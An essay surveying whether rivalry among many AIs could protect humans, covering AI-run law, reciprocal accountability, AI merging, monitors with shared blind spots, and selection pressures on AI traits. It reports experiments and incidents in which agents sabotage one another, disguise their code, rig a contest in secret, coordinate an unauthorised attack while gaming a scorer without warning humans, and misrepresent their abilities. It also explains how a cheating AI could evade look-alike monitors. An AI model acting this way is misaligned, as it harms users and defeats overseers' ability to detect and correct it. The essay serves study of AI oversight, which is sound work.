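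A law that many AIs enforce could solve the commitment problem when only one AI grows stronger. In the example with 19 AIs, the other 18 could make that AI keep its promises to humans. If all 19 grow stronger together, humans' protection depends on whether the AIs still need that law to deal with one another.

Goldstein proposes giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. Wars between states often stay limited because both sides recognise a coast or a border as a place to stop, and AIs in data centres inside human cities have no such border. But a separate territory would also draw a clear line between humans and AIs. The proposal makes most sense if the two are already hostile blocs, and it could help turn them into blocs if they aren't. Goldstein's other suggestion, making AIs citizens of existing democracies, fits better with Grace's advice.

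### Law that AIs write for themselves

Hanson's argument requires AIs to use the same law for humans as for each other, but AIs may not need human courts forever. Goldstein describes how they could build their own institutions. They might start with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money for research and make collective decisions by online polls. Later they might collect taxes to fund police forces that protect AIs from rogue humans and other AIs. Such a government could protect AI property without protecting human property.

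Existing law would have some advantages over a new system. Everyone knows its rules, and many AI property rights would depend on human ones. If an AI bought its land from a human, a court that declared human titles invalid would put the AI's title in doubt. But the AIs could remove that doubt by confirming everything AIs owned on a certain date and nothing humans owned, much as the powers at the Berlin Conference disregarded African claims.

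AIs could also take human property through rules that apply equally to everyone. Suppose a plot of land is worth $100,000 and every owner must pay a 3% annual tax. An AI that earns $10,000 a year from its plot can easily pay the $3,000. A family that earns $1,000 a year from an identical plot must find another $2,000 every year or sell. Only AIs that also earn little from their land have a reason to see the tax as a precedent for robbing AIs. The expectation that they could be next, which leads AIs to oppose open confiscation, therefore does little to protect humans from the tax.

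Many Californian homeowners faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, when rising house prices pushed up their property taxes. In 1978 voters approved Proposition 13, which capped the tax at 1% of a property's assessed value and generally limited increases in that value to 2% a year until the property was sold. Homeowners could vote for the measure even if they no longer worked. Humans living under laws made by AIs would need a comparable say in those laws, or would have to rely on AIs that benefit from the same limits.

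## Rival AIs as a check on one another

A cap on taxes or a ban on theft protects humans only if somebody notices when an AI breaks it. Human police and auditors may be too slow to do this once an AI can hide one transfer among millions. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science fiction writer David Brin predicts that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch AIs that lie or cheat. He wants people to make AIs compete to catch one another and to reward those that report misconduct.

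### Reciprocal accountability

Brin calls this arrangement reciprocal accountability, in which powerful parties restrain each other because each gains from exposing the others' wrongdoing. He argues that nothing else has ever worked against kings, lords and monopolists, and that centuries of preaching hardly affected the worst of them. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin lists five areas that rely on it: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports.

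Cold fusion is an example from science. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, a possible source of almost unlimited energy, in a jar at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and within months few physicists believed the claim. A politician deciding whether to fund the chemists didn't have to understand nuclear physics, because rival scientists had the skill to test the claim and could build their reputations by refuting it.

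Brin hopes people could rely on AIs in the same way, even after people can no longer follow what AIs do. The AIs watching for cheating would improve along with the AIs that cheat. Legislators wouldn't have to list every forbidden act in advance, because a rival could report a trick they hadn't imagined.

For this to work, an AI must earn more by reporting a rival's fraud than by keeping quiet. Suppose an AI can make $100,000 from a fraud, and a rival that notices would get a $15,000 reward for reporting it. The cheat can offer the rival $20,000 to keep quiet and still make $80,000. If ten rivals notice, paying each of them $20,000 would cost $200,000, which is more than the fraud brings in. Brin's scheme therefore needs many watchers that don't act as a group, but AI sellers have sometimes colluded on prices.

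Rewards also give AIs a reason to accuse honest competitors. A penalty for false reports would discourage this, but somebody has to decide which reports are false. Courts have judges and science has journal editors, but Brin does not specify a procedure for AIs. If humans judge the reports, a skilful argument could mislead them, as it can mislead the judges of AI debates.

### Why each AI would need a name

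Punishment deters an AI only if it falls on the same AI that cheated. Say an AI can gain $100 by cheating a customer and has a 20% chance of getting caught. If getting caught would lose it $1,000 in future business, cheating costs it $200 on average and isn't worth it. But if it can reopen under a new name for $50, cheating costs only $10 on average. Reopening is easier for a program than for a human swindler, who has to move to another town, because a program can copy itself in seconds.

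Brin would therefore require every powerful AI to have a lasting identity of its own. Part of the AI, which he calls a Soul Kernel, would stay on a particular piece of hardware at a known place, although the AI could do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and other AIs could contact that hardware to confirm whom they were dealing with, and refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. Less capable AIs would need a registered AI to vouch for them. Brin prefers hardware to a purely digital identity code because he expects clever AIs to learn to forge codes.

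An AI could lose its kernel through a court judgment, or because the owner of the computer hosting it no longer wanted it. The AI would then have to find another trusted host or become an outlaw. Brin thinks refusals to do business with unregistered AIs could spread much faster than new laws. But the refusals would have to be common enough to hurt those AIs, and one that charged 10% less would probably find some customers.

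It is also unclear what counts as one AI. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a model and one copy commits fraud, a court could punish that copy or all of them. Deleting one copy would barely hurt the company. Shutting down all 10,000 would give the company a strong reason to be careful, but would also cut off thousands of customers whose copies had done nothing wrong. Brin wants a limited number of distinct AIs of roughly equal strength, which is far from how companies run AI agents today. He admits such a system would be difficult to set up.

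### How humans could tip the balance

Brin also expects rival AIs to want humans as allies, because even slow, dull allies may have resources that decide a contest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a similar hope for coalitions.

Wu's student dissertation describes how humans might benefit from AIs that care nothing about them. One AI might stop another from wiping out humanity because it expects its rival to gain more from the extinction than it would. AIs might also be too busy with each other to attack humans, which could give humans time to recover some strength. If some AIs supported humans and others opposed them, humans could join the friendlier side. Wu adds that AIs and humans could agree on rules in advance, so that if one AI misunderstood what people wanted, the others would resist it before it did too much damage.

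Wu doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. The value of human support depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. Suppose one AI has 49 units of power, another has 45 and humans have 6. The gap between the AIs is 4, so humans can decide who wins. If the AIs have 60 and 34, human support can't change the outcome, and neither AI has a reason to offer humans anything in return for it.

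Suppose the gap between the rival AIs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 units. Humans with 6 units then hold the deciding vote 15% of the time, and humans with 1 unit hold it 2.5% of the time. If the AIs keep growing and humans don't, this influence shrinks even if the AIs remain closely matched.

Humans would also have to choose the right ally. Brin expects people to fall for clever ploys and relies on competing AIs to warn them. That helps if people can tell a sincere warning from another ploy.

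A contest between AIs could be dangerous for humans whichever side they support, especially if attacking is easier than defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why attacking may be easier in computer security. If a system has 20 weaknesses and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 5% chance of repairing the one the attacker will use. Defence becomes reliable only when the defender has found nearly all the weaknesses, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that large investments may eventually favour defence. Until then, AI police might identify an attacker without being able to stop the attack.

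### Whether AIs would rather deal with each other

The idea that rival AIs would check one another assumes that at least some of them oppose the others when humans are the target. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky questions whether a balance of power would help. He argues that if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans, even if many companies and governments each have their own AIs.

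Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first AI with human-level abilities could then run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. He assumes that training takes about 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The owner could also buy more computers with what the copies earned.

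The estimate explains why humans would be in trouble if AIs united against them, but Karnofsky assumes in this essay that they do unite. By the same arithmetic, humans would have 150 million helpers if half of the copies sided with them. The dispute is therefore mainly about how easily AIs could unite against humans.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about this subject since the 2000s, thinks rival AIs could cooperate with little difficulty. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considers two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each lacks some of the other's information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but a bigger company has more trouble keeping its managers and employees working in its interest rather than their own. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better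 than it suits companies.

Two AIs would merge by creating a third that pursued a combination of their goals. They could agree on its design, build it where both could watch, and hand over their resources a little at a time before shutting themselves down. Neither would have to trust the other much at any step.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs that can coordinate easily would not need laws among themselves, and so would have no reason to keep the laws that protect human property. He also argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that refuses human control, because humans could then interfere with the joint AI too. The AIs most useful to humans might therefore be left out of the strongest coalitions, and their developers would be under pressure to give up control.

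Merging is difficult, however, because the AIs must agree on how to combine their goals. Suppose one AI wants forests, another wants telescopes, and each owns 50 plots of land. Each plot is worth 1 point to the first AI as a forest, or 3 points to the second as a telescope site. A merged AI that maximized total points would build telescopes on all 100 plots, leaving no forests. The first AI would insist on a different formula, such as 50 plots for each purpose. The AIs would still have to bargain over that formula, and each would have reason to exaggerate how much it could gain by refusing to merge.

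Readers also replied to Dai that a neural network may not contain a separate, readable description of its goals that another AI could copy. They added that a program that can hide copies of itself around the world may be harder to punish for breaking a promise than a person, who has only one body. Dai answers that developers will try many kinds of AI, and the ones that cooperate well will have an advantage. One reader objected that an AI that enjoys the benefits of cooperation without contributing its share might do even better.

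Today's AIs can't merge in Dai's sense, and their ability to coordinate may improve only gradually. But humans could lose out long before AIs become perfect at making deals, because two AIs would only need to reach an agreement with each other more easily than either could with humans.

### Rival powers and the peoples between them

Another comment under Dai's post compares humans to peoples colonised by Europeans. European countries fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world among themselves fairly peacefully. The commenter imagines a Native American who expects European laws and the European balance of power to protect his people too, and says he would have been "disastrously wrong".

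The comment also mentions the Boxer Rebellion, an uprising against foreigners in China. In 1900 eight powers, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Japan, sent troops against it, captured Beijing and made China pay a huge indemnity. Russia and Japan were at war four years later, and by 1917 all eight were fighting in the First World War, on opposite sides. Their rivalry didn't stop them from acting together against a weaker country when it suited them all.

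Some weaker peoples have gained from rivalry between stronger powers. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. Siam was never colonised, although it had to give up Laos and other outlying territories.

Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European countries and used them to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. The Iroquois stayed neutral between Britain and France for much of the early 18th century, and each gave them gifts to keep them from joining the other.

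The protection often ended when relations between the powers changed. After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, its commander in North America cut back gifts to Native peoples. The Iroquois had lost most of their land by 1800. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy divided Ethiopia into spheres of influence without making it a party to the agreement. Italy conquered the country in 1936, and Britain and France did little to stop it because they hoped for Italian support against Germany.

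A rough calculation shows why Siam survived. Say two powers would each gain 20 units by dividing the country between them, but trying to agree on a division carries a 10% risk of a war in which each would lose 300. The expected loss is 30, so they leave the country alone. If better diplomacy reduces the risk to 3%, the expected loss falls to 9, and they divide it. AIs that were very good at making deals with each other would also run a lower risk of conflict, so a position like Siam's might not protect humans for long.

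The weaker peoples who did well also had something that one power wanted or didn't want its rival to have, such as fighters or a strategic position. Humans will have a lot to offer at first, including data centres, power stations and the legal right to run them. They would get better terms for their support early on, while AIs still need humans to provide these things.

The comparison with colonialism leaves out an important advantage humans have. People build AIs and try to shape their goals, whereas Africans did not build the European powers or choose their goals. If even a few powerful AIs cared about humans, they might refuse to join an agreement to divide human property, and the others would have to deal with their resistance.

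### How AI agents have treated each other so far

In an experiment reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic gave three of its agents conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They locked each other out of the computer and wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' software. Some disguised their own code as another agent's.

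Such disguises would undermine Brin's scheme, since a watcher can't report the right culprit if one AI can pass for another. This problem supports his view that AIs need identities that are hard to fake.

Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or not at all. With the newer and more capable Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code, apologised and asked a human to decide.

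In several other runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it reminded itself not to let the others notice. The agreement was better than sabotage, but the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for without consulting those users.

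In another experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent to look for a liar, but it could find the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. More capable models may therefore be better at monitoring other agents.

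A watcher that discovers something must also convince the others. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice. Each agent also knew facts of its own, which together pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of AIs may therefore overlook a warning when only one member has the information behind it.

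In every run of the programming conflict, the three agents were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how AIs from competing companies would treat each other. The agents also had no reward for reporting misconduct and no lasting reputation to protect.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents had the opportunity to report each other. OpenAI was testing their ability to find security flaws, and each was supposed to work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents instead used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

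Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack. Many believed their assigned tasks were impossible and looked for ways to trick the automated scoring system, and the attack grew out of that effort. One agent became an important coordinator without being appointed and gave out hundreds of assignments.

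According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but with few exceptions they joined in anyway. The website *The Hugging Face Incident* quotes three agents that considered warning humans, and reports that METR looked for evidence that any agent had tried to warn them and found none.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AIs will report each other. Any one of the 1,200 agents could have raised the alarm, but none did. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of warning a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about 6 in a million (0.99^1,200). Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or their decisions weren't independent.

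But these agents were hardly rivals. They came from one developer, had similar tasks and could all benefit from the same trick. Brin's scheme depends on rewarding agents for exposing one another, and none of these agents stood to gain by doing so. A fair test would use agents from competing companies, give them an easy way to contact a human and reward them for accurate reports.

The investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the events they were investigating. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no specific lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. A model from another company would at least have had less in common with the agents under investigation.

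### Watchers that miss the same things

Even honest AI monitors can fail together if they are too similar. Suppose a bank uses three AIs to look for fraud, and each misses 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent, only 1 in 1,000 frauds will get past all three (0.1³).

Now suppose half of each AI's errors come from a shared blind spot, so every AI misses the same 5% of frauds. Each AI also independently misses about 5.3% of the remaining frauds, so its total error rate is still 10%.

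| Number of AIs checking | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

If AIs share a blind spot, adding more of them as checkers soon stops helping. A bank that has ten AIs check a transaction might not realise this, since their unanimous approval looks very convincing. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people can mistake such agreement for independent confirmation.

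The article cites a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has four possible answers and the wrong ones are equally tempting, independent errors would match only a third of the time. Some of the difference may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people, rather than from how developers build the models. But the largest and most accurate models, which people would most want as watchers, made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

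Copies of a single model can behave very much alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which left them worse off.

Different instructions can make copies of an AI model somewhat less alike. Anthropic had one group of agents search for security flaws together and choose for themselves where to look, while other copies of the same model each searched an assigned part of the code. The group found 266 flaws. The separate agents used about a quarter as much computation and found 21, including 9 that the group had missed.

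Shared blind spots are more dangerous when an AI cheats deliberately. If the bank's watchers are copies of the cheating AI, it can test its frauds on itself and use only those it fails to notice. The 5% of frauds that all the watchers miss could then make up nearly all the frauds they face.

Gradient Institute recommends combining AIs that have really different training with human reviewers and simple rule-based checks. The bank could gain more from a different kind of checker than from a better one. If it already has three similar AIs, adding a fourth like them would leave the share of missed frauds at 5%. Adding a cruder program that misses 30% of frauds but doesn't share the AIs' blind spot would reduce that share to 1.5%. The program would also catch 70% of the tricks that a cheating AI had chosen because its copies would miss them.

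## What traits competition between AIs selects for

In selection, variants that get copied or funded more become more common. Developers build on the AIs that sell well and drop the rest, so buyers' choices gradually change what AIs are like. For example, a bank that wants different kinds of AI fraud checkers can only buy the kinds that developers still sell.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, new individuals must resemble the ones they came from, and some variants must leave more copies than others. The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply outside biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses web browsers as an example. Browsers differed in speed and features, and each new version kept much of the old one. People abandoned Internet Explorer because many websites didn't work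 in it, and Microsoft's current browser uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

### How fast a trait can spread

Suppose 1% of AI systems have a certain trait, and in each generation they leave 10% more copies than the others do. At first there is one system with the trait for every 99 without it. This ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, so after n generations it is

(1/99) × 1.1^n

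If 1% of systems start with a trait, and the ratio of systems with it to systems without it grows 10% each generation, half of all systems have the trait after about 48 generations (ln 99/ln 1.1) and 99% have it after about 96. If the ratio grows only 2% each generation, reaching half takes about 232 generations.

AIs have no fixed generation length. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, suggest two ways to think of a generation. It can end when users replace agents that do worse than their neighbours' agents, or when a provider gives its underperforming agents new instructions or a new underlying model. The time a trait needs to reach half the population depends heavily on how often this happens:

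| One generation | 10% advantage | 2% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four months (a new model) | 16 years | 77 years |
| A week (a firm revises its agents' instructions) | 11 months | 4½ years |
| An hour (agents rewrite their own instructions) | 2 days | 10 days |

Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, perhaps with millions in a human lifetime. That estimate assumes that nobody interferes, but a developer that dislikes a trait might remove it from all its products with one update.

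### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because companies will adapt agents to different jobs, new agents will build on old ones, and some will spread more than others. He expects the agents that spread most to have traits that help them do so at the expense of humans. He calls such traits selfish, whether or not the AI intends anything by them.

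One of his examples is the male lion, which often kills cubs fathered by other males because their mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A lion that cared for every cub would have fewer of its own, so a gene for such kindness would not last. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, which leaves them more time to find food and lay more eggs.

Hendrycks compares an AI agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to make more money and be copied more. He also compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that a firm's daily operations depend on. If the firm has to cut costs, it will probably switch off the first and keep the second, even if nobody there wanted an AI that was hard to remove.

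Animals also help each other, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would lead AIs to help humans. Vampire bats feed members of their group that have found no blood that night. Animals may help others that can return the favour, that share their genes or that make their group stronger. Hendrycks thinks these mechanisms could lead AIs to cooperate with each other but would not lead them to help humans. Humans would have little to offer far more capable AIs, and a group of only AIs might outcompete one that included humans.

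He therefore recommends withholding rights from AIs for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. Salib and Goldstein recommend nearly the opposite, because they see property rights as a way to keep the peace.

In Hendrycks's view, choosing an AI because it is more competitive is easily seen as natural selection, even though a person makes the choice. A common objection is that this is artificial selection, because people choose which AIs to build as farmers choose which cows to breed. Hendrycks sees little use in the distinction, because competition limits what people can choose. A manager might prefer a cautious agent but buy a reckless one because a rival firm has it and is winning customers.

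### AIs as domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AIs, and then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody chooses what survives and reproduces.

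Competition between breeders doesn't necessarily make animals dangerous. Greyhound breeders have competed for speed for generations, yet most greyhounds are gentle, because biting doesn't help a dog win races. Similarly, whether competition between developers produces dangerous AIs depends on whether dangerous traits help an AI sell.

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AIs have so far been more like dogs, because humans decide which ones get made. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, for example; GPT-4 didn't produce it by copying itself and competing in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from each other and make large changes on purpose, while natural evolution mostly works through small random changes within a family line.

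Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated animals and AIs can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much less dangerous. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures it exposed led to costly settlements and helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Regulation helped make both industries safer.

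AI is hard to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders didn't understand how inheritance worked either, and they still produced tame animals. They also made mistakes. Some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, and breeding bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

### Who controls copying, and what buyers can see

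*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, and *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, agree that AIs which copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be very dangerous. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry considers this close to his own distinction between domesticated and feral AIs, but he thinks *Evolvable AI* overstates how near the danger is.

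*Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that society shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before guarding against serious or irreversible damage. The researchers want humans to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

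Control over copying protects people only if they can recognise the traits they don't want. Take a bookkeeping agent that cheats its owner's suppliers and so leaves 10% more copies per generation than an honest one. If owners discover and scrap a share d of the cheating agents in each generation, cheating becomes less common when

1.1 × (1 − d) < 1

which means that d must be more than about 9%. If the advantage is 2%, discovering 2% of the cheats is enough. Moderately good inspections could therefore stop a trait from spreading, provided that owners want to stop it. An owner who profits from the cheating may prefer to keep the agent.

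Inspections can also select for agents that are good at hiding their cheating. If owners catch 20% of the clumsy cheats per generation but only 2% of the skilful ones, the clumsy ones decline by 12% relative to honest agents, while the skilful ones grow by about 8%. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception alone can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce it, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive over many generations without their developers finding an effective response. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this.

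Their reply is convincing for traits that developers test for repeatedly. It is weaker when a trait harms people the developers never hear from, such as the suppliers in this example, because the trait could spread for many generations before anyone looked for it.

### What experiments have selected

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* how a market can select for a harmful trait that nobody intended to reward. They gave 20 agents a new arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. The agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

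In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of one). When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version without money in which they replaced two random agents per round. Averages over ten runs were:

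| Version | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens used, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The charge per token made accuracy collapse because the model needs to write out its working to solve such problems. The surviving instructions told agents to be "a silent calculator" or to show no steps. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, all the final agents descended from a single original agent, which never happened under random replacement.

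No agent could have planned this, since the agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid them. Accuracy seemed to rise under random replacement, though the change was not statistically significant, so rewording the instructions may by itself have made agents more careful. The comparison with random replacement shows that selection caused the fall in accuracy.

Pilgrim and colleagues controlled all the copying, so their agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. The agents still became nearly useless where the market paid for wrong answers, though the same process made them accurate where mistakes were expensive. Real customers would soon notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice similar shortcuts in a long legal report. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents that rewrote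 their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts.

### How selection changes cooperation

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether agents would become more generous over ten generations. In each generation, 12 agents took turns giving resources to each other, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Agents could see how a recipient had recently treated others. The better-performing half survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

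Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average, while GPT-4o agents became less so and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Results also depended on how much the first generation gave away. Claude's groups succeeded in the three runs where it gave at least 50% of its resources on average, and failed in the two where it gave 44% and 47%. When agents could spend resources to punish each other, Claude's groups did better, but Gemini's agents punished so often that they ended up with fewer resources.

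Selection may not have caused all of these changes. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so Claude may have tended to write generous strategies even without selection. The models are also old now.

In another early experiment, Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies then competed in a simulation where successful ones tended to replace the others. Cooperative strategies usually came to dominate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends this work to newer models and raises the possibility that better reasoning will make aggressive strategies more effective.

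Selfishness can help an agent do better than others in its group but make the group do worse than other groups. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of language models had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a likely loss. In an invented example, four players have $10 each and lose whatever they have kept if they contribute less than $16 in total. If three players give $5 each and the fourth gives $1, they reach the target, and the generous players keep $5 each while the stingy one keeps $9. If two players give only $1 each, the fund gets $12 and everyone loses what they kept.

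A stingy player never does worse than the others at the same table. If selection acts only among the four players at one table, stinginess can spread even though it makes the group more likely to fail. If selection acts across many tables, stingy players at failed tables do worse than generous players elsewhere.

The experiment fits this pattern. When selection acted within a single group, it favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. With a 90% risk of loss, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers picked models at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead when the risk was moderate or high. The favoured model could change when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a candidate model.

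The kind of competition also affects how aggressive agents become. In the simulated world of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of the actions of agents competing for survival, even under moderate pressure. When all agents survived but competed for mates, none attacked.

Developers can change a model's cooperativeness faster than selection did in these experiments. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. At this rate, a trait can become common in fewer than 48 generations. The results don't show whether the developers intended these changes or whether buyers preferred the new models because of them.

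More cooperation between AIs is also not always good for humans, since AI sellers may cooperate to fix prices. To protect people, selection would have to favour AIs that cooperate with humans in particular, and none of these experiments tested for that.

### Balanced ecosystems and surviving markets

People who expect many AIs to keep each other in balance sometimes compare them to an ecosystem, such as a forest where owls eat mice without wiping them out and thousands of species coexist. Some simulated populations of AI agents also stay balanced. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users copied whichever AI assistants performed better. No single type took over, and the mix of assistants fluctuated around a stable pattern.

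But ecosystems that have lasted a long time look balanced partly because the species that lost are gone. Suppose people put pike and minnows into 100 ponds. In 90, the pike eat all the minnows and then starve, and in the other ten both survive. Someone who later studies the ponds that still have pike finds minnows in every one and might conclude that the two fish live together well, even though the minnows had only a one in ten chance of surviving. Statisticians call this error survivorship bias.

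Lake Victoria in East Africa had hundreds of species of small fish called cichlids, many of them found nowhere else. In the 1950s people introduced the Nile perch, a large predator that helped wipe out many of these species within a few decades. On the Pacific island of Guam, the brown tree snake, which probably arrived in military cargo in the 1940s, wiped out most species of forest birds. Both places eventually reached a new balance without the lost species.

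These two cases can also mislead, because people remember disasters better than the many introduced species that died out or did little harm. They show that an introduced species can destroy an ecological balance, but not how often this happens. Hendrycks fears that AIs could act like an invasive species. Unlike the birds of Guam, humans can anticipate the arrival of AIs and decide how many to deploy.

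Markets are subject to the same bias. About half of new businesses in the United States close within five years, so the shops that survive on an old shopping street make a shopkeeper's chances look better than they are. They are less misleading about how well customers do, because customers usually lose little when a bakery closes, and a better bakery may even take over the space. People who expect to be customers of AIs can therefore take some comfort from markets where firms often fail, but people who have to compete with AIs for work also need to consider the firms that closed.

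Customers can also mistake the effects of laws for the effects of competition. Most medicines on sale today are reasonably safe, but competition between drug makers did not achieve this alone. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent, which killed about 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The safety of today's medicines is therefore weak evidence that a new market without such laws would be safe.

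## Competitive pressure on the firms and states that deploy AI

Competition can do harm even when every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Suppose ten companies fish the same lake, and each uses an AI to help decide when to send out the boats. An extra day of fishing earns a company $1,000 but reduces future catches by $3,000, or $300 for each company. An honest AI will advise its owner to fish the extra day, because doing so gains the company $700 whatever the others do. If all ten fish the extra day, each earns $1,000 and loses $3,000.

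None of the AIs has misled anybody. Each owner would be $2,000 better off if all the boats stayed in harbour, but an owner who keeps only their own boats in harbour loses $700 and saves few fish. The owners need an agreement, and giving each of them a better AI doesn't automatically produce one.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or AI causing it.

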